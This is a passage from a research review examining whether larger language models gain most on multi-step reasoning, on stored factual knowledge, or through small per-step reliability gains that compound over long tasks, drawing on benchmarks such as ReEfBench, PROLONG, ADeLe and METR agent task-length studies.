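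The team then pretrained OLMo language models of 4M, 20M, 300M, 1B and 4B parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in two invented tasks that the text was very unlikely to contain. Both tasks used 100 random tokens with hidden values from 0 to 99. One task was to judge which of two tokens had the lower value, and the other was to add two values and keep the last two digits. Examples appeared at rates from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks even when examples were much rarer, and they also solved pairs they had not seen in training.

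The weight updates were also consistent with this explanation. In the 20M model, updates from ordinary text often lined up with the direction that mattered for the comparison task, with an average similarity of 0.10. In the 1B model the average was close to zero, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what the model had learned.

The pattern that models with equal loss have equal abilities held when the comparison task appeared ten or more times per batch. At one example per batch, however, larger models did better on the task than smaller ones with the same loss on ordinary text, and the smaller models levelled off one after another.

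This evidence is strong for rare tasks and much weaker for complex ones. The OLMo runs varied only frequency, because Huang and colleagues found the complexity of a natural task hard to define. Both invented tasks take a single step. Some runs on the artificial mixture also varied complexity, with each task needing between 2 and 12 features to capture 90% of its signal. In those runs, frequency alone no longer predicted what a network would learn, but utility still did. However, the rarest task was also the most complex and the most common was the simplest, so rarity and complexity rose together. A network can also learn a task's features separately and in parallel, whereas the steps of a derivation depend on one another.

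This mechanism applies to multi-step reasoning only if long derivations are rare in training text or draw on many features. Both are plausible, but obscure facts are also rare, and the mechanism applies to them at least as naturally.

### What happens as problems get deeper

Benchmarks that vary the depth of reasoning test the claim more directly. The clearest figures come from *ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which uses generated logic problems of the form "all dogs are vertebrates, Rex is a dog". The prompt supplies all the facts. A problem's level is the number of layers of inference between the premises and the conclusion, and there were 100 problems at each level from 3 to 11. The table gives the accuracy of four Qwen3 models in thinking mode, in which they write long chains of thought.

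| Level | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B | Lead of 32B over 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 95% | 97% | 98% | 4 points |
| 4 | 92% | 93% | 94% | 99% | 7 |
| 5 | 77% | 89% | 95% | 100% | 23 |
| 6 | 28% | 76% | 80% | 79% | 51 |
| 7 | 22% | 52% | 69% | 74% | 52 |
| 8 | 9% | 33% | 42% | 50% | 41 |
| 9 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 | 2% | 3% | 4% | 11% | 9 |
| 11 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% | 4 |

The lead widens from 4 points to 52, then narrows to 4 again. With 100 problems per level, the standard error of the largest lead is about 6 points, so chance cannot explain the rise. Without thinking mode, the lead peaks earlier, at 40 points on level 5.

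Of these four models, only the 32B was trained with reinforcement learning, which may account for part of its lead. The 4B and 14B models don't differ in this way, and the 14B's lead over the 4B is still largest at the middle levels: 3 points at level 3, 52 at level 6 and 3 at level 11. Going from 14B to 32B made no reliable difference at any level. For this family and this task, most of the benefit of size came below 14B.

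The gap at level 11 closes partly because the scoring counts only final answers. Fu and colleagues also parsed the models' working to find how many layers of correct inference each one reached. At level 11 the 4B model averaged 4.4 layers and the 32B model 6.1, so the larger model got further but still almost never finished. At the lower levels the 4B and 8B models paused to reflect more often than the 32B model, but their reflections less often led to a new or deeper inference. Fu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, which is close to what the view predicts.

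The lead also rose and then fell in the addition task that Laber and colleagues used, and their fitted curves show where such a hump should peak. With decay constants s for the smaller model and b for the larger, the lead is greatest at length

n = ln(b/s) × s × b / (b − s).

Laber and colleagues estimated that doubling the parameters multiplies the decay constant by about 1.61. Ignoring the floor in their fitted curve, a model with twice the parameters then leads by at most 17 points, on lists about 1.26 times as long as the smaller model's decay constant. That length is about 33 numbers for a constant of 26 and about 250 for a constant of 200. The list length at which the larger model leads most therefore increases as both models grow. A slight improvement in every step would also produce the ReEfBench hump.

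*StepBench* (2026), a test of practical procedures, is consistent with the rising half of the hump. With thinking mode off, Qwen3 4B scored 11.2% on producing a full plan and Qwen3 32B scored 73.8%. The gains were much smaller for detecting an incorrect step (49.7% to 57.3%) and putting steps in order (38.0% to 48.6%). Writing a whole plan surely takes more dependent decisions than spotting one bad step, but the tasks also differ in kind and scoring, so we can't attribute the contrast to length alone.

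Newer and larger models also fail when problems require enough steps. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) introduced PROLONG, in which a model reads a logic program and decides whether a statement can be proved from it. The paper tested eight models from the first half of 2026 at depths from 0 to 22. All were nearly perfect on shallow problems, but beyond depth 10 most scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. Its lead over most of the others therefore widened and then shrank as depth increased, but OpenAI does not disclose the model's size.

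Depth in PROLONG also understates the work involved, because it measures only the longest branch of the proof, while every rule in the program is needed. Input length rises with depth: a typical program has 95 rules at depth 10 and about 2,400 at depth 22. To separate the two effects, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs. Average accuracy fell from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10, which confirms that depth lowers accuracy even when input length is fixed.

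Their regression, however, gives each model a single adjustment that applies at every depth, so it can't show whether a larger model's advantage grows with depth. The estimated odds of a correct answer are about five times higher for Qwen3.5-27B than for Qwen3.5-4B, but the far larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked below the 27B model. The Qwen3.5 models also often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10, so some of their failures may reflect the output limit.

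More steps do not always widen the gap between larger and smaller models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open models of up to 27B parameters on simple chains of 1 to 128 "if X then Y" rules. Most models were close to perfect throughout, which left almost no room for a gain from scale. Small models may be able to handle 128 easy steps, but this result may be weak evidence of that because the correct answer was always "True". When the premises contradicted each other and the expected answer was "Indeterminate", the instruction-tuned models scored essentially zero, including those of 24B and 27B. A habit of answering "True" would explain both results.

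Training on the task can also offset a very large difference in size. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a 4B model trained by reinforcement learning on synthetic logic problems solved 40% of those at depth 28. Among six strong models that had not trained on the problems, only Qwen3.5-397B, which has about a hundred times as many total parameters, did as well. The scores are rough because there were only 30 problems per depth, and the small model's skill may not carry over to other kinds of reasoning. But the result fits Huang and colleagues' suggestion that showing a model more examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than adding parameters.

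## The case that larger models gain most on stored knowledge

On the opposing view, the number of parameters mainly determines how many facts a model can store, while its reasoning depends more on how developers trained it and how much computation it uses for each answer. Nobody can work out by logic who wrote a particular journal article, so a model that answers correctly without a search tool must have stored the author's name in its parameters, and each additional fact of this kind takes up more storage capacity. Long addition, by contrast, is one procedure that works for any pair of numbers, so a model that has learned it can add longer numbers by writing out more steps.

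*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that models store roughly two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a 7B model could store about 14 billion bits and a 70B model ten times as many. Writing out more reasoning steps would not let the smaller model recover a name it never stored. The view therefore predicts that larger models gain a lot on obscure facts and little on multi-step problems that supply their own facts, at least between models with similar reasoning training. The evidence that larger networks retain more rare tasks also fits this view, since most facts are rare in training text.

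### Gopher's uneven gains

Early support came from Gopher, a 280B model that DeepMind presented along with several smaller versions. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) compares Gopher with the best of the versions up to 7.1B on 152 tasks. DeepMind trained them all on the same number of tokens from the same collection of text, so size was the main difference. Gopher scored higher on about nine tasks in ten. On 79 tasks the relative improvement was more than 25%, equivalent to going from 40% correct to over 50%.

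Some of the largest improvements were in medicine, science, technology, the social sciences and the humanities. The smallest average improvement was in predicting ordinary text, but that was measured in bits per byte, which leaves little room for relative gains. Mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense gained least among the tasks that DeepMind scored by accuracy. The smaller models already did fairly well on common sense, which limited the possible gain. Gopher did worse than a smaller version on tests of abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, so a high starting point can't explain the mathematics results.

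FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, gives a better-controlled comparison because DeepMind tested its models both with and without the evidence for judging each claim. Accuracy rose steadily with model size when the evidence was withheld, but Gopher did only slightly better than the 7.1B model when it was provided. We would expect this if the larger model's main advantage was that it had stored more of the facts.

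Reading comprehension results are evidence against the view that larger models gain most on stored knowledge. In RACE, a set of school English exams, a passage supplies the facts. Gopher scored 71.6% on the high-school part and the 7.1B model scored 30.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Extra stored knowledge can explain little of that 41-point gain.

The weak results in mathematics are also limited evidence about reasoning. DeepMind scored nearly every task as multiple choice, by checking which option the model gave the highest probability, so the models never wrote out any working. In the chain-of-thought results that Wei and colleagues published the following year, the largest models benefited most from writing out their steps. The Gopher comparison therefore shows only that size did little for mathematics done in a single pass, not that it does little for reasoning in general.

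### How recall grows with size

Smith and colleagues measured recall more directly. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from health and climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. They used a program to check each title, author list, year, venue and identifier against online databases, and a language model to judge whether the work was relevant. They then multiplied the two results to get a score from 0 to 1. Across 16 dense models from 1B to 405B parameters, average scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of size, which accounted for 79% of the variation (R² = 0.794).

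They then fitted the scores for individual topics:

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic (a stand-in for how often it appears in training text), and σ is the function that converts log-odds into a number between 0 and 1. Each doubling of model size adds about 0.45 to the log-odds. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula predicts a score of 0.12 for an 8B model, 0.37 for an 80B model and 0.62 for a 400B model. Making a model ten times larger raises the predicted score as much as having over a thousand times as many works on the topic.

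Their proposed explanation is that a network stores more facts than it has independent directions to store them in. The stored facts overlap, so retrieving one also brings up traces of others. The network can retrieve a fact only if the fact's signal, which grows with how often it appeared in training, is stronger than this interference. A larger network has more directions and less overlap, so it can retrieve rarer facts. The works that the models recalled correctly fit this account, with a median of 2,419 citations for the 8B Llama 3.1 and 806 for the 405B version.

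Factors other than size also affect scores substantially. The formula explains 60% of the variation between individual scores, and size alone explains 42%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, slightly above Qwen3 32B at 0.29, with a quarter of the parameters.

Smith and colleagues also plotted mixture-of-experts models by total size and found much the same trend across 28 models (R² = 0.712). They do not report the fit for active size, so this result can't show that total size is the better predictor. Some pairs of models suggest that total size matters a great deal. Llama 4 Scout and Maverick both have 17B active parameters, but Scout has 109B in total and scored 0.21, while Maverick has 400B and scored 0.61. Total size still overstates what these models can recall relative to dense models. Qwen3 30B-A3B, with 3B active parameters out of 30B, scored 0.20, between the dense 8B (0.05) and 14B (0.23)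 models of its family.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but can't retrieve. It uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as encoded if the model can usually supply it when prompted with the passage leading up to it. A fact counts as known only if the model can also answer four questions about it, two of them in reverse (for example, asking which band first played at a certain club instead of where the band first played).

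Between the 1B and 27B versions of Gemma 3, the share of facts that the model had not encoded and could not work out by reasoning fell from 85% to 23%. Retrieval did not improve as much, and a growing share of the remaining errors concerned facts that the model had encoded. The strongest models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, so more parameters could add very little. Rarer facts leave more room for improvement. Smith and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing rural school dropout.

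Neither study measured reasoning, so neither compares gains in recall with gains in reasoning. Reasoning could have improved just as steeply as recall.

### Comparing the two gains directly

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared knowledge and reasoning across 16 models, from 2B to about 30B parameters, on 24 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by what most of the questions require. Eight mostly test factual knowledge, such as medical exam questions and music trivia. The other sixteen mostly require inference or calculation, including competition mathematics but also everyday common sense and reading comprehension. They concluded that knowledge rises more consistently with size than reasoning does. Their main example is Gemma 3, which they describe as gaining substantially in knowledge and only modestly in reasoning.

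For Gemma, the contrast comes from rescaling the scores. For each group of benchmarks, the rescaling set the lowest average of any model to 0 and the highest to 1. The knowledge averages ran from about 46 to 79 points and the reasoning averages from about 24 to 83, so a one-point gain in knowledge moved a model almost twice as far on the plot as a one-point gain in reasoning. On the raw scores, going from 4B to 27B raised Gemma 3's knowledge average by 14.5 points and its reasoning average by 14.7. On the 0-to-1 scale, those nearly equal gains become about 0.44 for knowledge and 0.25 for reasoning.

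Qwen2.5 better supports the conclusion that larger models gain most on stored knowledge. From the 3B to the 14B version, the raw knowledge average rose by about 21 points and the reasoning average by about 7, or by 11 when the prompt asked for written steps. More than half of the knowledge gain comes from three yes-or-no tests of whether a model can spot made-up information. The 3B model averaged 49% on these, no better than guessing, and the 14B model averaged 89%. Without those three tests, the knowledge gain is about 13 points, which is still larger than the reasoning gain but not by much.

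Ceilings and floors on scores affect both groups of benchmarks. Gemma 3 4B already scored 87% on SciQ, a set of science questions, and only 7% on AIME problems. The answer formats also differ, since every knowledge benchmark is multiple choice or yes-or-no, while several of the mathematics benchmarks require the model to produce a number.

Wang and colleagues tested how much the options in multiple-choice questions help models by replacing the right one with "none of the above", which then became the correct answer. Accuracy fell by a median of 35 points. When they added "none of the above" as an extra wrong option instead, accuracy fell by about 1 point. The models evidently relied on seeing the correct answer, in both science and mathematics. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, so multiple-choice tests may understate how much larger models gain in knowledge.

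Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to separate the two abilities within each question. A model first had to choose an option immediately, without any working (fast thinking), and then had to answer the same question after reasoning at length (slow thinking). They took fast accuracy as the measure of knowledge, and slow accuracy minus fast accuracy as the measure of reasoning. Reasoning can correct wrong answers, but it can also spoil right ones, so

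reasoning gain = (share of wrong answers corrected × share wrong) − (share of right answers spoiled × share right).

They tested 15 models on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The table shows three sizes from each of the two largest families.

| Model | Fast accuracy | Reasoning gain | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | −3.9 points | 29.9% | 32.8% |
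| Qwen 7B | 67.8% | 4.0 | 36.5% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 1.5 | 33.9% | 6.8% |
| LLaMA 1B | 35.1% | 0.1 | 29.4% | 52.6% |
| LLaMA 8B | 60.3% | 5.4 | 40.0% | 17.3% |
| LLaMA 70B | 81.1% | 1.3 | 38.1% | 7.2% |

From the smallest to the largest model, fast accuracy rose by 26 points in the Qwen family and 46 in the LLaMA family. The reasoning gain rose by only 5 points and 1 point. Yang and colleagues conclude that size benefits knowledge more. (One sentence in their conclusion states the opposite, apparently by mistake.)

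A ceiling accounts for much of the difference. Qwen 32B gets only a fifth of the questions wrong on its first attempt, so reasoning has little left to correct. To remove this effect, one can apply the larger model's correction and spoiling rates to the smaller model's fast accuracy. For Qwen this gives

0.339 × 46.1 − 0.068 × 53.9 ≈ 12 points,

compared with the −3.9 that the 1.5B model achieved. The improvement in reasoning is then about 16 points instead of 5. The same calculation for LLaMA gives 22 points instead of 1. Knowledge still gains more in both families, but by a much smaller margin. The calculation may even be unfair to the larger models, whose remaining errors are presumably on harder questions.

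Most of the improvement in reasoning came from models changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of wrong answers they corrected barely changed, and even the lowest figures may partly reflect luck, since a model that guessed again at random among four options would correct a quarter of its mistakes. Training affected this share more than size did. QwQ 32B, a Qwen model with reasoning training, corrected 55% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% for the ordinary Qwen 32B.

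The more serious problem is the definition of knowledge. One example question from Yang and colleagues is how many ways a department can assign twenty courses to ten professors, two each. If a model immediately picks the right formula, this is counted as retrieved knowledge, although the model may have done some of the reasoning internally. The 26- and 46-point gains therefore combine better recall and better single-pass reasoning in unknown proportions.

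### Rating what each question demands

Benchmarks usually mix knowledge and reasoning, so another approach is to rate what each question demands. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built ADeLe, a collection of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A language model rated every question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Five of the scales cover knowledge of different fields, and eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning and identifying relevant information. For example, a chemistry problem might rate 4 for knowledge of natural science and 2 for logic.

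Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. When they measure success on level-3 logic questions, they leave out any question that rates above 3 on another scale. This keeps a model's ignorance of advanced chemistry from lowering its logic score. Unlike a benchmark average, the resulting score should not change much if a test has more easy or more hard questions.

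In one study of 15 models from three families, ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size and was lower in small and distilled models. Models trained to write long chains of thought, even a distilled one with 7B parameters, did clearly better on logical and quantitative reasoning. This is good evidence for one half of the view, that training can raise reasoning without a matching rise in knowledge. It is weaker evidence for the other half, that size does little for reasoning, because the study compared differently trained models rather than one family's gains on the two kinds of scale.

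The scaling curves, which plot ability against parameter count, do not settle that either. Abilities in general rose only marginally between the two largest LLaMA models (90B and 405B) and between the two largest distilled Qwen models (14B and 32B), so the levelling-off was not specific to reasoning. Comparing the slopes of two curves also assumes that a step from 3 to 4 is as large on a knowledge scale as on a logic scale. Zhou and colleagues designed the scales to be comparable, but the size of each step still depends on how they worded the levels.

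Another ADeLe scale, volume, bears directly on multi-step problems. Putting ten simple additions into one exercise, and giving credit only if all ten are right, makes failure much more likely without making any of the arithmetic harder. Zhou and colleagues count this as extra volume and leave the quantitative reasoning rating unchanged, which prevents a set of easy tasks from being counted as a test of advanced reasoning. But a chain of ten easy steps, each depending on the last, might also rate high on volume and low on reasoning. ADeLe's reasoning scales therefore measure mainly how hard the thinking is, and they could barely show a model's advantage on long chains of easy steps.

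Another scale, from 0 to 100, rates how hard an answer is to guess, which separates multiple-choice questions from open ones. Most of the earlier comparisons do not control for guessing.

### Inkling and Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models whose results at first seem to support the knowledge view. Inkling has 975B total parameters (41B active), about three and a half times as many as Inkling-Small, which has 276B (12B active). The larger model has broader and more accurate factual knowledge, but it doesn't appear to reason better. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, Inkling-Small scores 31.6% to Inkling's 29.7%, and it leads at every thinking budget.

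The results on multi-step work are mixed. Inkling beat Inkling-Small by 23.7% to 15.5% on τ³-Banking, a multi-step test of AI agents. It also wrote more, about 8,400 tokens per task against 5,100, so some of its lead may come from extra computation rather than size. DeepSeek's V4 Pro also beat the smaller V4 Flash on this test, by 26.0% to 22.9%. But Inkling-Small beat Inkling on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two tests on which the models write tens of thousands of tokens per task.

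The two models also differ in training. Thinking Machines Lab started Inkling-Small later, with a different mix of pretraining data and an improved recipe. It trained the model partly by distillation from Inkling, then with two more weeks of reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Some of the smaller model's reasoning ability may therefore come from the larger one. An Inkling trained with the newer recipe might well have regained the lead on Humanity's Last Exam, so comparing these two models can't isolate how much size contributes to reasoning.

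The better training closed the gap in reasoning but not the gap in knowledge, which is still some evidence that size matters more for knowledge. If size mattered equally for both, one might expect a better recipe and a larger teacher to help with both. But the change in pretraining data could also explain this, because a mix with more mathematics and code would favour reasoning at the expense of facts. Thinking Machines Lab does not say how it changed the data.

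### Written reasoning also improves recall

All these comparisons assume that knowledge and reasoning can be at least roughly separated. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) give a good reason to doubt this in *Thinking to Recall*. They used three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They took a thousand questions from each of two collections. Most of the questions ask for a single fact and need no deduction. For each question, they sampled up to 100 answers and checked whether any was correct.

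Reasoning helped all three models on both collections. The gap between models with and without reasoning persisted and often widened as the number of attempts grew, and in some cases reasoning nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's success rate. If reasoning had only raised the probability of answers that were already likely, the gap should have closed with more attempts. The missing facts must therefore have been in the parameters, but the models could almost never produce them without reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues found no sign that reasoning helped more on questions labelled as complex, although there were too few of these for a precise comparison.

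They traced the effect to two causes in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of it comes from the extra computation alone. When they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one collection and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. (Rows of dots had not helped the models of 2022 with word problems.) Most of the rest comes from related facts that the model mentions while reasoning. They extracted these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit. However, wrong answers were more common when the model had made up some of the intermediate facts.

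Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern. In models built for long reasoning, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 20% of those they had not encoded. But in the test of scholarly references, reasoning lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 0.29 to 0.21, while it raised the 8B model's from 0.05 to 0.11.

These results make the subtraction that Yang and colleagues used harder to interpret. If a model recalls a date only after writing about the period, the method counts the correct answer as a gain from reasoning, even though the model deduced nothing. The measured gain in knowledge from scale also depends on whether the models are allowed to reason before answering. Among Gekhman and colleagues' three models, the least capable gained the most from reasoning in relative terms. If the same is true within a model family,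 letting every size reason would narrow the gap in factual recall, because part of a larger model's lead on direct questions comes from easier access to facts that the smaller model has also stored.

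## The case that larger models gain a little on every step

A larger model can outperform a smaller one by a wide margin on long tasks even if it is only slightly more reliable at each step. This third view is the simplest of the three because it requires neither a special gain in reasoning nor a larger store of facts.

### How small gains multiply

Suppose that a task takes n steps and that a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps. Suppose too that it never repairs a mistake. The model then solves the task only if every step is right, so

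success = p × p × ... × p = p^n.

The table applies this formula to a smaller model that gets 90% of steps right and a larger one that gets 98%.

| Steps | Smaller model | Larger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 31 |
| 20 | 12% | 67% | 55 |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 13% | 13 |

The larger model is 8 points better on a single step in every row. Its lead on the whole task peaks at about 19 steps and then shrinks, because the larger model starts to fail too. A researcher who tested these two models on problems of 1 to 20 steps would therefore conclude that size helps most on complex tasks, but testing them on problems of 20 to 100 steps would suggest that it helps most on the simpler ones.

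A model's horizon length, H, is the number of steps it can complete before its success rate falls below a chosen target, s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a target of 50%, H is about 6.6 steps for the smaller model and 34 for the larger, so an 8-point difference in accuracy per step makes the horizon about five times longer. The same gain in accuracy lengthens the horizon much more when p is close to 100%. Raising p from 90% to 90.5% adds less than half a step, whereas raising it from 99% to 99.5% doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138. A test of single steps would show that doubling as a gain of only half a point. Sinha and colleagues, who derive this formula, conclude that short tests can give a false impression of slowing progress.

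### A task with nothing to recall and nothing to plan

Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task tests the view almost directly. They distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). The prompt supplies the dictionary and the next word, so a larger model can do better only by executing more reliably. In the main experiment, the models also had to give each new total without writing out any working. Each model attempted 100 sequences.

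Most of the models almost always got the first turn right, but their accuracy soon diverged. In both families, larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, and the gain from each increase in size showed no sign of shrinking. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its sequences.

The formula predicts the direction of these results but not their size. A model that got 99% of turns right throughout would have a horizon of 69 turns, while a horizon of 15 corresponds to about 95.5% per turn, so accuracy must have dropped after the first turn. Part of the drop is probably due to the total starting at zero, which means the first turn takes a lookup but no real addition. But when Sinha and colleagues scored each later turn separately, counting an update as right if it followed from the model's previous total, accuracy kept falling as the conversation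 went on.

One possible reason that size helps with such easy steps is redundancy. A large network may contain several circuits that do the same job, so that the majority can override an error in any one of them. Sinha and colleagues imitated this by sampling many answers from a Gemma 3 model on each turn and taking the most common one. Accuracy rose only slightly and did not reach that of a larger model.

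### How a model's own mistakes affect it

Accuracy on later turns could fall because the conversation is longer or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues measured accuracy on turn 100 with all the earlier answers corrected, and again with a chosen share of them made wrong.

Even with an entirely correct history, most models were less accurate on later turns than on the first, so length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Larger models largely avoided this decline, and three with more than 200B parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still close to perfect at turn 100.

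When Sinha and colleagues put mistakes into the history, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as they added more. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors. Even the three largest models got worse as the share of mistakes rose.

Thinking did cure it. In thinking mode, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of right ones. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The setup also deletes the thinking from earlier turns, which may lead the model to work out each turn afresh. Other remedies were less successful:

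- Gemma 3 models that wrote out ordinary chains of thought still suffered from the effect.
- Asking models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results, partly because the checking used up the space available for the conversation.
- Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but that works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs.

Self-conditioning breaks the formula's assumption that a mistake on one step does not affect the chance of success on the others. But it does not explain the short horizons, because Sinha and colleagues count a sequence as a success only until its first mistake, and self-conditioning can begin only after that. Accuracy can also fall simply because a sequence gets longer. This can shorten the horizon, and the effect is smaller in larger models.

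Because of self-conditioning, multiplying a model's average accuracy across steps can underestimate how well it does on long tasks. Suppose a model gets 98% of steps right after a correct step but only 50% right after a mistake. Over a long run it gets about 96.2% of steps right, and raising that average to the 20th power predicts that 46% of 20-step runs will be flawless. The true figure is 0.98^20, or 67%, because the mistakes bunch together in the same runs.

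Self-conditioning matters most where a model has a chance to recover. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number the records in a long ledger, then changed one of its earlier counts by ten. The model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs. When Serval put the true count before every later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

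Evidence from realistic work is harder to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent based on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Difficult files could explain much of that difference, since they cause both the first failure and the later ones. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) adds that researchers established self-conditioning using altered histories that weren't connected to a real environment. When an agent has damaged a real file, cleaning up its history does not repair the file.

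Thinking also lets a model take many more steps within one reply. Sinha and colleagues measured how many dictionary words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, no model managed more than six, including the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. With thinking, DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Size still mattered once models wrote out their working. When each turn added ten words, larger models in both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families lasted for more turns.

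### Lists of up to 500 items

The five models that Laber and colleagues tested all write out long reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek had trained them on the outputs of its much larger R1 model. Besides the addition and lookup tasks, the models did two yes-or-no tasks, in which they judged whether a string of brackets was properly nested and whether a string of ones and zeros had an even number of ones. All four tasks used inputs of 2 to 500 items.

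Success on addition falls exponentially, in the same form as p^n, so each decay constant can be converted into an accuracy per number, p = exp(−1/constant). The table shows these accuracies, again ignoring the floor in the fitted curves and assuming that a model always succeeds on an empty list.

| Size | Decay constant | Implied accuracy per number | List length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
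| 1.5B | 26 | 96.3% | 18 |
| 7B | 67 | 98.5% | 46 |
| 14B | 131 | 99.2% | 91 |
| 32B | 212 | 99.5% | 147 |
| 70B | 364 | 99.7% | 252 |

Accuracy per number rises by less than 4 points from the smallest model to the largest, but the manageable list becomes fourteen times longer. This illustrates the third view. Laber and colleagues estimate that the decay constant grows as N^0.69, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.85 for the exponent, so doubling the parameters cuts the error rate per number by a little over a third. They describe the returns as diminishing because the exponent is below one. Doubling the manageable length takes about 2.7 times as many parameters.

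Some of the improvement on addition may instead come from coping better with long inputs. The decay constant also rose on the lookup task, where the model finds the number at a given position and needs no arithmetic or running total. It rose about ninefold, from 75 at 1.5B to 679 at 70B, though unevenly, with 615 at 14B and only 287 at 32B. However, the models may have counted along the list, since their correct answers got longer as the lists grew, and that would make lookup a chain of steps too.

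The other two tasks give much weaker support. A model that guesses on them is right half the time, and on long strings the larger models' accuracy levelled off near 50%. The smaller models' accuracy fell towards zero because they often gave no answer. When Laber and colleagues fitted a separate accuracy floor for each model size, the curves fitted much better and the exponents dropped. At the recommended sampling setting, the exponent was 0.07 for brackets and 0.25 for ones and zeros, and both intervals included zero. Much of the apparent gain from size on these tasks may reflect larger models finishing their answers more often.

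Correct answers did not get systematically shorter as models grew. This suggests that larger models make fewer errors over a similar amount of work, as the third view holds, rather than finding shorter solutions. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek built the four smaller models on Qwen models and the 70B on a Llama model. Their tokenizers differ, so the same text can have a different length in tokens, and the different base models could also affect accuracy. At least the addition result does not depend on the 70B model. Among the Qwen-based models, the decay constant rises eightfold as the parameters increase 21-fold, which implies almost the same exponent.

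### Do steps fail at a constant rate?

The steps in adding numbers are unusually similar. For more practical work, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed a version of the formula that replaces steps with the minutes a person would need for the task. Ord used results from METR, a research organisation that tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured how long people took to do them. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each of those minutes, doubling the length of a task squares its success rate, and the agent has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does.

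This model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated the two lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own paper, reports 80% lengths between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% lengths for the models it tested, so the formula seems to overestimate how often agents succeed on short tasks.

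After Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the data, Ord changed his mind, and he now thinks that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on. But as Ord had pointed out in his original paper, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 80% on the other half. It solves 51% of the ten-step tasks and 41% of the twenty-step ones. If the failure rate were the same for every step of every task, a 51% success rate at ten steps would imply only 26% at twenty. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task, because most of the tasks on which the agent gets through ten steps without failing are easy ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind cannot rule out a constant failure rate within each task, or even a rising one.

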